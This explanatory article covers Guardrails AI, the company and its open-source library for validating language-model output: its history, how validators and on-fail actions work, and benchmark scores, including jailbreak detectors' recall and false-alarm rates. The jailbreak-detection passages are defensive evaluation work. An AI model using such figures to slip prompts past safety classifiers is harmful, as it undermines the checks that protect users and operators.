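# Guardrails AI: the open-source framework for checking language model output and the company behind it

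## The company from its founding in 2023 to its sale in 2026

Guardrails AI was a San Francisco start-up that made software for checking the output of large language models. Its best-known product is Guardrails, an open-source Python library that developers install as guardrails-ai. The company was founded in 2023, raised $7.5 million in early 2024, and stayed independent for a little over three years. On 9 September 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI.

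A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt. It may answer the same prompt differently each time. A person chatting with a model can usually tolerate this, but software that uses the answer often can't. For example, a program may expect a number in a certain field, and the model may put a sentence or a made-up number there. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Models can also leak data, for example by repeating a customer's email address to somebody who should not see it.

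A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects the model's input or output and can block, change or log it. The Guardrails library builds these checks out of validators, which are pieces of code that test a value against one criterion and return pass or fail. Some criteria, such as whether a number falls within a range, can be tested with a fixed rule, while others require judgment. The company's launch announcement, *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (TMCnet, 2024), lists a health insurance agent who never gives medical advice, an attorney who never cites made-up cases, and a support agent who knows not to recommend a competitor. A developer who uses an LLM in these jobs has to write down and enforce rules that people follow without being told.

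### Origins of the project

The library came out of Shreya Rajpal's attempts to build applications with LLMs. In a May 2023 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, she said that the applications she was building at the end of 2022 often worked well but also often failed. As the developer, she could control them only through the prompt, and she described people typing their instructions in capitals and adding exclamation marks in the hope of getting the right output. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the code repository to 29 January 2023. The code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially.

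Her favourite test case was her own Chase credit card agreement. In *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails with Shreya Rajpal*, another podcast interview from 2023, she told The Cognitive Revolution that she wanted a model to read the agreement and return its key terms as structured data. She knew a lot about what a correct answer would look like without knowing the answer itself. An interest rate had to be a number within a reasonable range, the name of a fee had to be short, and each rate needed a description relevant to it. A program can test for many properties like these.

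According to The Org's page on Shreya Rajpal, she joined the perception team at the self-driving car company Drive.ai in July 2018, moved to Apple's Special Projects Group in June 2019, and became a founding engineer at the machine learning start-up Predibase in August 2021. She led Predibase's machine learning infrastructure team, according to a Stanford Law School speaker biography. She left the company in March 2023, about two months after the Guardrails repository appeared.

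Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution that in a self-driving car, a powerful but fallible perception model feeds its results into a decision-making system that follows rules. Engineers have to keep the connection between the two from breaking when the perception model performs badly. She told Latent Space that even Drive.ai used smaller learned components, with guarantees at the boundaries between them, rather than one learned system from end to end. Guardrails applies the same idea to LLMs by leaving the model unchanged and checking what crosses its boundary. Rajpal acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because most people who build on an LLM rent it from another company and can't train it on more data when it fails, as developers in traditional machine learning can with the models they train.

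Rajpal argued that better models would not make the business unnecessary. She expected models to get cheaper and faster and to handle longer inputs, but not to become reproducible. A model can give different answers to the same input even when its temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters its choice of words, is zero. Providers also change their models without warning, and Rajpal had to rewrite one of her own prompts after such an update stopped it from working. Users will also always send inputs that nobody tested.

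The last of these points supports the product better than the first. A validator can't make a model's output reproducible. It can only catch answers that break a written rule, so it is useful only while models keep breaking such rules. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised this issue from his experience at his company, Waymark, which used LLMs to write video scripts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, already kept to the required output format without being shown examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less dependable but about twenty times cheaper. On that view, a guardrail is mainly a way to use a cheaper model, and its value shrinks as cheap models improve. Rajpal accepted cost and speed as one motive but was more interested in applications where other software depends on the model's answer. Labenz still thought the need would last, since developers attempt harder things with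 each better model.

Rajpal also assumed that OpenAI had internal guardrails, as she had noticed that the web addresses in its models' answers were now valid more often. But she replied that no single set of checks suits everyone. Someone building a tool for content creators had told her that the models' built-in caution was a drawback because it made the writing sound less authentic. Whoever builds an application has to set the rules for how cautious its writing should be.

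### Founders

Four people founded the company: Rajpal, Diego Oppenheimer, Safeer Mohiuddin and Zayd Simjee. AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*, a profile last checked against company sources in August 2026, lists all four, as does Zonebourse's *Diego M. Oppenheimer*, a business directory entry. Published accounts differ mostly because some name only some of the founders, and the shorter lists don't rule out the full one. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, mentioned only Rajpal and Oppenheimer, a Seattle entrepreneur, when it covered the company in 2024. Craft's *Guardrails AI*, another directory entry, lists everyone but Oppenheimer. Harvey's announcement refers to "co-founders, Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee", but in a sentence about who would be joining Harvey.

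In May 2023, Latent Space's episode guide called Rajpal a "solo founder", and one of the hosts observed that she had written by far the most code, with her husband second and everyone else a long way behind. She had quit her job and was already working on the library full time, because she thought that if LLMs failed to have the impact people hoped for, the reason would be their unreliability in large-scale use. Asked about a business model, she said she was interested in entrepreneurship and was still working out such questions. The Org dates her time as chief executive from May 2023.

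Oppenheimer had already run a company, Algorithmia, a marketplace for algorithms that he co-founded and that DataRobot bought in July 2021. Zonebourse lists him as Guardrails AI's finance chief, secretary and director, but the entry still shows him running Algorithmia, so it may be out of date. The Org's *Diego Oppenheimer* lists him as a co-founder and board member. He was also a partner at Factory, a venture capital firm and incubator that invested in Guardrails AI, so he had an interest in the company both as a founder and through one of its investors.

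### The seed round and the investors

Guardrails AI formally launched on 15 February 2024 at the AI in Production conference and announced its funding the same day. It also opened Guardrails Hub, a catalogue of ready-made validators that developers could install. In the company's launch post, *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), Rajpal wrote that the unpredictability of LLMs had created a "trust barrier" that was slowing their use in critical applications, and that she and her colleagues had founded the company to change this.

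The money was a seed round, usually a start-up's first substantial investment. Zetta Venture Partners, a firm that backs young companies selling AI to businesses, led it. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Zetta, lists four other investors: Factory, Pear VC, Bloomberg Beta and GitHub Fund. The Bangkok Post reported that a sixth, SCB 10X, which is not on that list, announced its own participation. SCB 10X is the technology investment arm of Thailand's SCB X group and was developing a series of Thai language models called Typhoon. It also contributed to the library, adding a validator that checks whether a model has answered in the intended language.

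Ian Goodfellow, Logan Kilpatrick and Lip-Bu Tan also invested as individuals. Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, an early method of generating realistic images, and had worked with Rajpal at Apple. The company said it would use the money to hire engineers and product staff and develop its products.

No later funding round has come to light. VCBacked's *Guardrails AI*, a funding database entry from mid-2026, dates the last investment to February 2024 and gives a total of $7.5 million, and Craft gives the same total. These databases depend on announcements and can miss a small private investment, so the company may have raised more than the seed round. If it didn't, the money had to last 31 months, at about $240,000 a month before any income from customers, which is enough for a small team.

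Harvey's announcement lists the investors as Zetta, Bloomberg Beta, Pear VC, Factory "and Microsoft", but no account of the seed round mentions Microsoft. The name probably refers to GitHub Fund, which is in the 2024 list but not in Harvey's. *Announcing the M12 GitHub Fund* (Mitra, 2022) described it as a joint fund of GitHub and M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm, for seed investments in open-source start-ups. GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, is "part of the Microsoft family of companies", according to Microsoft's *M12 ventures down a new path*.

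The dates fit as well. In January 2024, three weeks before the seed round became public, GitHub (2024) reported that GitHub Fund had invested in ten companies. It named seven, not including Guardrails AI, and promised to announce the other three later. Guardrails AI may have been one of those three. Microsoft may have made a separate, unannounced investment, but nothing in the public record points to one, and GitHub Fund's stake could naturally be described as Microsoft's.

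### The sale to Harvey

Harvey launched in 2022 and sells a cloud platform that law firms and companies' legal departments use to search, review and draft documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026), a customer can store up to 100,000 documents in it and ask questions such as which supplier contracts a new regulation affects. Harvey announced its purchase of Guardrails AI on the same day it announced $550 million of new investment, about 73 times Guardrails AI's entire seed round. The investment valued Harvey at $15.5 billion, according to Harvey (2026), though some press reports give $15.6 billion. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reported that Harvey had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and had more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the 100 largest American law firms.

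Harvey bought Guardrails AI to help with its own agents, which are LLM systems that carry out a task in many steps and decide for themselves what to do next. In its announcement of the purchase, Harvey (2026) wrote that its agents now do legal work that runs over hours and days, which leaves no room for errors found only after delivery. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said that every law firm asks the same question before letting an agent near client work: "how do you know what it will do?" Rajpal said that the hard part of releasing an AI system was "knowing how it behaves on the inputs nobody thought to test".

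That is close to what she had said in 2023, but as she told Latent Space at the time, agents are a harder case than the credit card agreement. Her method relies on a developer knowing beforehand what a good answer looks like. An agent sets some of its own goals, so something would also have to generate the criteria for judging whether it had met them. She called this "a hard problem to solve" and said she did not want a solution in which models merely checked one another. By 2026 the company had a second product, Snowglobe, which tests a chatbot on simulated users before release, and Harvey's announcement cites that work along with the library. The company's label in 2024 was "AI assurance company", but Harvey introduced it as "an AI security platform for agents".

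Rajpal, Simjee and their team joined Harvey's product and engineering organisation and were to start immediately on what Harvey calls its Applied AI initiatives. The announcement does not mention Oppenheimer or Mohiuddin. Harvey did not disclose the price, and neither did Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey on the deal and is also one of its customers. Without a price, it is unclear whether the seed investors made money.

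Guardrails AI was Harvey's fourth acquisition of 2026. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation and acquires Guardrails* reported that Weinberg looks mainly for strong teams rather than particular products, and treats every purchase, whatever its size, as an "acquihire", a deal made chiefly to hire a company's staff. In keeping with that, he promised to put the Guardrails AI team's "know-how" underneath every agent that Harvey ships. Harvey praised the open-source library in its announcement and quoted its download figures, but did not say who would maintain it.

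## How the framework checks and corrects model output

A program that uses Guardrails calls the LLM through a guard, an object that wraps the model call, runs one or more validators and records what happened. In the simplest case, described in Guardrails AI's *The Guard*, the developer gives the guard a prompt and a model name, much as in an ordinary model call. The guard returns the model's raw answer, the validated answer, and a flag that shows whether validation passed. Developers can also call the model themselves and pass the finished answer to the guard.

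### One call through a guard

A validator can check the user's message as well as the model's answer. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* shows a guard that looks for personally identifiable information. When a user introduces himself as John Doe and gives his email address, the guard raises an error, and the program can stop there.

If the input passes, the guard calls the model and parses the answer. Parsing matters mainly for structured output, which has to fit a fixed format, such as JSON with named and typed fields. According to Guardrails AI, parsing in versions 0.4 and 0.5 has three steps. The guard extracts the JSON from the conversational text that models often put around it. It removes fields that the developer did not ask for and, where it can, converts values of the wrong type, for example by turning the text "1" into the number 1. Output with small format errors can therefore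 pass every check.

The guard then compares the answer with the required format. If a field is missing or still has the wrong type, the answer is unusable, so the guard skips the validators, some of which run large models and need more computing than this comparison. In nested data, it checks the inner fields before the object that contains them. The developers assumed that an object whose contents fail will probably fail too, but according to the same account, this may be wrong. For example, a list can have the right length even if the items in it fail their checks.

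Each validator returns either a PassResult or a FailResult. Guardrails AI's *Validation* lists the fields of both. A PassResult normally leaves the value unchanged, though it can include a replacement. A FailResult includes an error message and sometimes a fix value, a corrected version of the text. It can also give the start and end positions of the passages that caused the failure. After a failure, the guard carries out the on-fail action the developer chose for that validator.

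The library logs every validator run, including the value before and after, the result, and the start and end times. When Rajpal showed an early version of these logs in 2023, one of Latent Space's hosts praised their layout but pointed out that monitoring software couldn't read them. Rajpal left that for later, and the current library can send its records to such software through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard.

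### What happens when a check fails

Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* explains the eight actions with a toy validator that searches for two swear words. In the example, the model outputs "damn you!", and the validator's fix value is the same text without the swear word.

| On-fail action | What the guard does | Result for "damn you!" |
|---|---|---|
| noop | Logs the failure and changes nothing | "damn you!" |
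| exception | Raises an error for the program to handle | An error |
| fix | Returns the fix value | "you!" |
| filter | Drops the failing field from structured output and keeps the rest | An empty response |
| refrain | Withholds the whole output | An empty response |
| reask | Sends the model a new request with the error message | A new answer |
| fix_reask | Tries the fix value, and reasks only if that also fails | "you!" |
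| custom | Runs the developer's own function | Whatever the function returns |

The default action when validation fails is noop, so a developer who adds a validator without choosing an action gets the bad text back unchanged, and only the flag and the log show that anything was wrong. The fix action works only with validators that supply a fix value. The PII validator does, and replaces John Doe's name and email address, for example, with placeholders.

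Much depends on the quality of the validator. The toy code deletes the swear word before it composes the error message, so a reask would send the model a message that "you!" contains toxic language. The search is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "Damn you!", and it ignores word boundaries, so it would change "damning evidence" to "ing evidence".

A guard can run several validators on the same field at once, and the actions they trigger on failure may conflict. An exception takes effect as soon as its validator fails. Otherwise, the guard waits for all the validators on that field and applies filter or refrain, whichever finished first. If neither applies, it merges all the reasks into one request. If there are no reasks either, it merges the fixes and applies them. A fix_reask counts as a fix if the repaired value passes and as a reask if it doesn't. A custom function counts as whichever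 action its result resembles.

Suppose two validators run at the same time on an answer that contains an email address and is too long. One validator can remove the address, but the other triggers a reask, so the guard discards the repair and asks the model again. When validators run one after another, their actions take effect in the order the developer listed them, and one validator can work on text that another has already fixed.

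### Checking text as it arrives

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. This makes checking harder, because the rest of a sentence can change whether a fragment seems harmless or rude. The library at first reran every validator on all the text so far each time a new piece arrived. For an answer that arrives in 20 equal pieces, a validator would process 210 pieces' worth of text instead of 20.

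Guardrails AI's *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* (2024) describes the replacement, in which each validator specifies how much context it needs. A PII check can work on one sentence, but a politeness check may need more to recognise sarcasm. The default amount is one sentence, according to Guardrails AI's *Streaming*.

Guardrails AI's documentation contradicts itself about which actions work on streamed text. A table in *Error and Remediation* allows only noop and exception, but *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* says that fixes work too. According to that page, the guard waits until every validator has enough text, then merges their corrected versions. If one validator replaces names with placeholders and another puts everything in lower case, the merged text should have both changes. The page warns of odd results where two corrections overlap,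 so a developer who relies on streamed fixes should test them on the installed version.

Reasking works poorly with streaming because the user may already have read the start of the rejected answer. An exception can stop the rest of an answer but can't remove the sentences already on the screen.

### Structured output

In 2023, developers used RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language) to describe the output they wanted. RAIL is a form of XML, which organises text with nested tags, much as web pages do. In an example from the README for version 0.3.0, the model has to explain a bank run in a tweet and supply a link for further reading. One tag describes the explanation, limits it to between 200 and 280 characters and sets reask as the on-fail action. Another describes the link and sets the guard to filter it out if it does not work. The guard inserted this specification into the prompt, along with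 an instruction to answer in matching JSON.

Rajpal told Latent Space that people asked her most often why she had chosen XML. She had started with Python classes but found them too wordy for specifying the structure of simple data. She also tried TypeScript, but had to fit everything about a field into its name. An XML tag could hold a field's description, checks and on-fail actions together, separate from any nested fields. Friends who were not engineers could learn it. However, many programmers disliked XML, and she was already planning a version for people who preferred to write code.

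That version uses Pydantic, a Python library for defining classes with named and typed fields, and the developer attaches validators to the fields. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0*, a 2026 upgrade guide, says that RAIL specifications that refer to validators by their registered names still work.

Guardrails AI's *Generate structured data* describes several ways to get a model to produce output in the format a class defines, depending on the model. Some models support function calling, in which the model fills in the arguments of a function the developer has described. The guard can present the desired output as such a function. Some models have a built-in JSON mode. For most others, the guard adds a description of the format to the prompt, but the model may not follow that description.

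Open models that run on the developer's own computer allow a stricter method, constrained decoding. An LLM writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and before each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, so the model can only output valid ones. Catrambone (2024), in *Generating Guaranteed JSON from open source models with constrained decoding*, explains that this is impractical for a model on somebody else's server because the developer's computer and the server would have to exchange messages for every token, and providers divide text into tokens differently.

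Catrambone's example is a receipt from a shop for adventurers. When only the prompt asked for JSON, the model left out two of the three required fields and added commentary. With constrained decoding, a small open model returned every field with the right type, but the meaning of the data was still unclear. The receipt lists two Boots of Water Walking at $100 and a total of $300, which adds up only if $100 is the price of both. The output gives a quantity of 2 and a price of 100, so a program that multiplied quantity by price would calculate a total of $400.

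### Kinds of validator

In July 2026, PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, listed 76 projects from Guardrails AI. About 65 are validators, and the others include the library itself and tools for Snowglobe. Validators were part of the core library until version 0.4.0 moved them to Guardrails Hub. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.4.0* explains that this change was meant to let developers install only the validators they needed. The validators moved to PyPI when the company retired the Hub in 2026.

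Many validators apply fixed rules. One checks that the length of a text or list is within set limits. Another checks that a database query is valid SQL, the standard query language, and can compare it with the structure of the actual database. These rules return the same result every time and usually cost very little to run. They also make cheap repairs possible. In 2023, Rajpal suggested that if a model misspelled a table name, software could substitute the closest real name without the cost of another model call.

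Toxic language is harder to define with rules, so the validator for it uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. The classifier scores the text, and the validator fails anything that scores above a threshold the developer sets. In the README for version 0.9.1, an example with the threshold at 0.5 flags "Shut the hell up!" The PII validators also use trained models, since no list of rules could cover every personal name.

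Other validators use an LLM as the judge. One grades an answer against criteria that the developer supplies. Another prompts the original model again to check whether its answer was relevant to the question. LLM judges can apply criteria that would be hard to express in code, but a model that misinterpreted the question the first time may well do so again. Rajpal said in 2023 that she wanted to avoid having models merely check one another, which is close to what these validators do.

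Different validators can check the same criterion in different ways. To detect hallucinations, one validator compares numerical representations of the answer and its sources, another uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and a third asks an LLM. They differ in speed and accuracy. All three need something to compare the answer with, and Guardrails AI's *Validators* shows how a developer passes in the source documents with each call. Developers can also write their own validators.

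### Where the checks run

Guardrails normally runs inside the developer's own program. Since version 0.5.0 it can also run as a separate server, which Guardrails AI's *Deploying Guardrails* recommends for production. The developer defines the guards in a configuration file and starts the server. Guardrails AI's setup guide says that a program that already uses OpenAI's software only needs to send its requests to the server's address instead. The server calls the model, runs the guard and returns an error if a check fails. Several applications can share one set of guards, and the model provider's access keys stay on the server. For wider use, Guardrails AI recommends packaging the server in a Docker container, a bundle that runs the same way on most cloud services.

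Some validators could once run their models on Guardrails AI's own machines, but the company scheduled that service to shut down on 6 August 2026. Developers now have to run those models themselves.

### How much a reask can achieve

Reasking looks very effective in theory. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers fail a check, that each new attempt has the same 20% chance of failing regardless of earlier results, and that the developer allows two reasks. All three attempts then fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8%, which is one twenty-fifth of the failure rate without reasking. The average number of model calls rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04, or 1.24.

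Real failures are rarely independent, because each attempt uses the same model and much the same prompt. If the source document doesn't contain the interest rate the developer wants, the model won't find it on a third try. Suppose instead that the model always fails on a hard tenth of requests and fails one time in nine on the rest. The first-attempt failure rate is still 20%, but about 10.1% of requests fail even after two reasks, at an average of 1.31 calls per request. Unlike a plain retry, a reask includes an error message showing what to change, which helps when the model could have followed the rule but didn't.

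Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. In *Generate structured data*, Guardrails AI extracts courier bookings from a chat and requires each customer's name to be exactly two capitalised words. One customer is "nelson and murdock", so the correct name, Nelson and Murdock, would fail because it has three words. If the developer had chosen reask, the model could satisfy the check by dropping the "and", and the guard would pass a wrong name.

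In the reask example in Guardrails AI's guide, the user asks for a made-up person with an email address, and a PII validator rejects the first answer. On the second attempt, the model supplies placeholders instead of a name and an address. That answer passes the check, but the user still has no made-up person. Passing shows only that the validator found no violation of its criterion, and every reask creates another chance for a bad answer to pass.

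In its documentation, Guardrails AI recommends automatic repair, through reasks and fixes, only for simple applications. As applications become more complex, it advises developers to switch to exceptions, so that the program can respond differently to different failures. A support chatbot could hand a customer to a human after one kind of failure and ask for clarification after another. This advice is sensible because the program usually has more information than the validator about what a failure means, but it leaves more of the work to the developer.

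### Contracts and guarantees

In 2023 the project promised "structure, type and quality guarantees" in its README. Rajpal told Latent Space that she had a contract with users, who would specify the output while she took on the work of getting it from models that kept changing. She limited the promise to content, since she could not control how long a provider took to answer. She also thought it could cover only what a program or a model could check. A developer could break a marketing article into a title, a summary and a body and set a length or reading time for each, but it was much harder to enforce that the article be witty.

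Dong, Mu and colleagues were sceptical of such guarantees in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024). They reviewed Guardrails and two other open-source tools, Meta's Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo, and concluded that all three supplied only basic infrastructure and lacked thorough study of whether developers could use it to build a satisfactory guardrail. They noted that Guardrails could check only text, not images or audio. They also wrote that existing guardrails seldom offer provable guarantees, and called for certified limits on how often a guardrail can fail.

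Dong and colleagues also objected to the design of Guardrails, which combines hand-written rules with trained models only loosely, with each part working separately. They called this the simplest approach and wanted researchers to explore closer combinations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, repeats the criticism in almost the same words. Loose coupling also lets developers change the model without rebuilding the checks, a practical benefit that neither paper weighs against the criticism.

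Later versions address some of these points. Dong and colleagues described RAIL's XML as a requirement, but developers could already use Pydantic instead by the time the Hub opened, the same month the paper appeared. The Hub also supplied ready-made checks, and the company later published a benchmark of validators, but neither is the systematic design process the paper called for. By July 2024, the library offered constrained decoding, which combines rules and the model more closely but controls only format and works only with local models. No description in PyPI's July 2026 listing mentions a validator for images or audio.

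The word "guarantee" fits some checks much better than others. A guard that enforces a length limit and raises an exception on failure blocks all text over the limit, but the same guard set to noop lets that text through. Toxicity and hallucination checks produce estimates whichever failure action is set, and the documentation gives no proven limit on how often they will be wrong.

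## How accurate and how fast the validators are

Most of the published measurements of Guardrails validators come from the company itself. On 12 February 2025 it released the AI Guardrails Index, which compares validators for its own library with other companies' products. Guardrails AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025), mentions more than 20 products in six risk categories, and the library's README gives the number as 24.

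The index ranks products mainly by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the check flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect check scores 1 and a check that does badly on either measure scores low. The front page of Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* shows these leaders:

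| Risk | Highest-scoring product | Score | Other product shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Detect Jailbreak | 0.81 | Anthropic's Claude |
| PII | Guardrails PII | 0.65 | GLiNER PII |
| Harmful content | Toxic Language | 0.72 | Google's content safety service |
| Off-topic answers | Restrict to Topic (Hybrid) | 0.93 | A Guardrails AI model |
| Mentions of competitors | Competitor Check | 0.67 | Google's entity analysis service |
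| Hallucinations | ProvenanceLLM | 0.77 | MiniCheck |

All six winners are validators for the company's own library, and the company also chose the test data. In a conference talk, *The LLM Guardrails Index*, Rajpal (2025) explained that the company used an existing dataset from the organisation AI4Privacy for PII. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules, it combined public datasets and rebalanced them because they contained too much role play. Role play still accounts for 46% of the attack labels in the index. The highest score in the table is for detecting off-topic answers, for which, she recalled, the company found no suitable public data and made its own.

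### Personal data and hallucinations

The PII test produced the widest gap. Rajpal (2024) reported in *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails* that the company's new PII validator had an F1 of 0.652, compared with 0.370 for Presidio, Microsoft's widely used free tool. Presidio took 0.016 seconds per check, while the new validator took 0.070 seconds on a GPU, a processor suited to AI models, and 0.653 seconds on an ordinary processor. A chatbot user would hardly notice the new validator's delay on a GPU but might notice it on an ordinary processor.

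Scores for people's names are below the average. In her talk, Rajpal put them at about 0.1 for Presidio, 0.44 for the company's validator and 0.45 for the open-source model GLiNER. Scores for email addresses and phone numbers were mostly between 0.8 and 1. Developers who use a PII validator to hide names can therefore expect many errors, even with the product that the index ranks first.

In the hallucination test, ProvenanceLLM scored 0.7662, MiniCheck from Bespoke Labs 0.7516, Microsoft's groundedness check 0.6478, Vectara's model 0.6318 and Google's service 0.4961. Guardrails AI's index lists ProvenanceLLM's delay as "4.2651 ms", but the unit must be seconds, since other delays in the index seem to have the same error. The index lists Claude 3 Haiku's delay in the jailbreak test as "1.8267 ms", while Rajpal's 2024 table has 1.83 for Anthropic and her post gives its delays in seconds. It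 lists Detect Jailbreak's delay as "0.0527 ms", while Rajpal put it at 54 milliseconds in her talk. A delay of 4.3 seconds also makes sense because ProvenanceLLM asks an LLM to compare an answer with its sources, according to Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM*.

MiniCheck took 0.69 seconds, about a sixth as long, and scored 0.0146 lower. If the score were plain accuracy, that gap would come to 13 of the 889 rows in the published hallucination dataset, which chance could explain. MiniCheck therefore looks like the better choice of the two for a live chatbot. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck* quotes an engineer at Guardrails AI who said that MiniCheck "blows everything else we tested out of the water".

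### Jailbreaks and the false alarms behind the score

Detect Jailbreak beat Claude 3 Haiku by even less, 0.8118 to 0.8101. An F1 score alone doesn't show whether a product's errors are missed attacks or false alarms, but Rajpal's 2024 post also gives accuracy, and the two figures together are enough to calculate both error rates.

Calculating each product's recall and false positive rate from its accuracy and F1 requires knowing the share of jailbreaks in the test. According to Rajpal's talk, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard flagged every prompt. Its accuracy was 0.500, so half the prompts were jailbreaks. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy is (1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2, and F1 is 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall + false positive rate). Solving these two equations for each product gives the rates below.

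| Product | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect Jailbreak | 0.815 | 82% | 19% | 0.054 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 0.810 | 92% | 35% | 1.83 |
| zhx123 | 0.750 | 84% | 40% | 0.032 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 0.733 | 67% | 16% | 0.097 |
| jackhhao | 0.707 | 92% | 68% | 0.010 |
| Llama Prompt Guard | 0.666 | 100% | 100% | 0.052 |

Claude missed less than half as many jailbreaks as Detect Jailbreak, but it wrongly flagged almost twice as many harmless prompts and took 34 times as long. Guardrails AI describes the same trade-off and recommends Claude for high-stakes uses. The times are not strictly comparable, because the company ran some models on its own GPU and called others over the internet. Without a GPU, Detect Jailbreak took 0.283 seconds.

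A false positive rate of 19% is high for a product that would check every message. The harmless prompts in the test may have looked more suspicious than ordinary traffic, in which case the rate would be lower in practice. The rate also depends on the threshold. The index refers to "Max F1", which normally means the score at the threshold that works best on the test data. Detect Jailbreak has a default threshold of 0.9, according to Guardrails AI's *Detect Jailbreak*, so a developer who keeps the default may get a different mix of errors.

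The same method could explain Llama Prompt Guard's odd result. When half the prompts are attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. If a detector can't beat that at any threshold, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 will make it flag everything. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which tested only other companies' products, found a false positive rate of just 0.6% for PromptGuard, probably a version of the same Meta model.

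### Whether anyone has reproduced the index

In *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here*, Guardrails AI promised "full reproducibility" through published data and code. Five of the six datasets are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the sixth is AI4Privacy's. In November 2025, the five had download counts between 12 and 240. There is no known independent rerun of the index.

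A rerun would use the same data, so it would not rule out the risk that a detector was trained on some of the test prompts. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, a dataset made for a thesis, comes with a warning that several jailbreak classifiers' training data overlaps substantially with common test prompts. The thesis covers other products, but the same problem could affect this test, because the company assembled it from public prompts and Detect Jailbreak builds on work by jackhhao, whose own model is also on the leaderboard. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* sets a stricter standard for its own comparisons, requiring the same data, threshold and test software for every product and a flag on models trained on the test data.

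The labels can also change a score. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared its own detector with others, partly on AI4Privacy data, while holding the false positive rate to 0.25%. An Nvidia detector found 61% of credit card numbers according to the original labels and 71% according to the paper's revised ones. A product's score on the index probably depends on AI4Privacy's labels too, though the study did not rerun the index.

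### Outside tests of Guardrails AI

Two outside tests included a Guardrails AI product. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 other products and model set-ups. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail. On five sets of attacks, Guardrails AI's product scored between 0.600 and 0.819, while Enkrypt's scored between 0.843 and 1.000 and took about a seventh of the time. Guardrails AI's product did comparatively well on long prompts, scoring 0.710 against 0.463 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

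Kumar and colleagues also tested how often each product blocks harmless requests. Guardrails AI had an F1 score of 0.907 on NoRobots, a set of everyday requests. If all the prompts in a test are harmless and a product passes a share *s* of them, the standard F1 formula gives 2*s* ÷ (1 + *s*), so the score implies that Guardrails AI wrongly flagged about 17% of the requests. This is close to the 19% implied by the company's own jailbreak figures, even though the NoRobots test came from a competitor and used different prompts.

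For another test, Kuamr and colleagues took the company's jailbreak dataset, removed the openly harmful prompts and treated the rest as harmless. Guardrails AI came 20th of 22 with 0.620, which implies it flagged about 55%. This result is harder to interpret because an instruction to ignore a model's rules, with no dangerous request, could be a jailbreak by Guardrails AI's definition and harmless by Enkrypt's. Part of the difference may therefore reflect disagreement about what the validator should catch.

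Guardrails AI did much worse in the second test. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested several products at their default settings on a set of prompts, a third of them malicious. Guardrails AI marked every prompt as malicious, which on this set gives a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. Services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all scored above 0.8. Another product, LLM Guard, let every prompt through.

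Wavestone and Enkrypt can't have tested the same set-up, because Guardrails AI passed most ordinary requests in Enkrypt's test. Guardrails AI has dozens of validators, and neither comparison names the one it used. A mistake in Wavestone's set-up may also explain its extreme result.

Results for Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails show how much a framework's error rate can depend on the task, the model behind it and the instructions it receives. NeMo also marked everything as malicious in Wavestone's test. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper that promotes its own tool for checking agents' actions, reports that NeMo wrongly blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine software commands. But in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a test on computer security logs, NeMo caught 94.5% of malicious inputs and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless ones. Neither paper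 tested Guardrails AI.

Presidio's scores vary widely too. It was the company's main comparison for PII in the index and was also available as a Guardrails validator. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives it F1 scores of 0.818 and 0.762 on two datasets, under lenient rules about where a name or address begins and ends. In *REDACT* (2026), it scored 0.195 and found only 7% of the most sensitive items, while two general-purpose LLMs found about three quarters. The index's score of 0.370 for Presidio is plausible because it falls within this range, but the company's lead of 0.28 on one dataset may not carry over to another.

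### False alarms when bad outputs are rare

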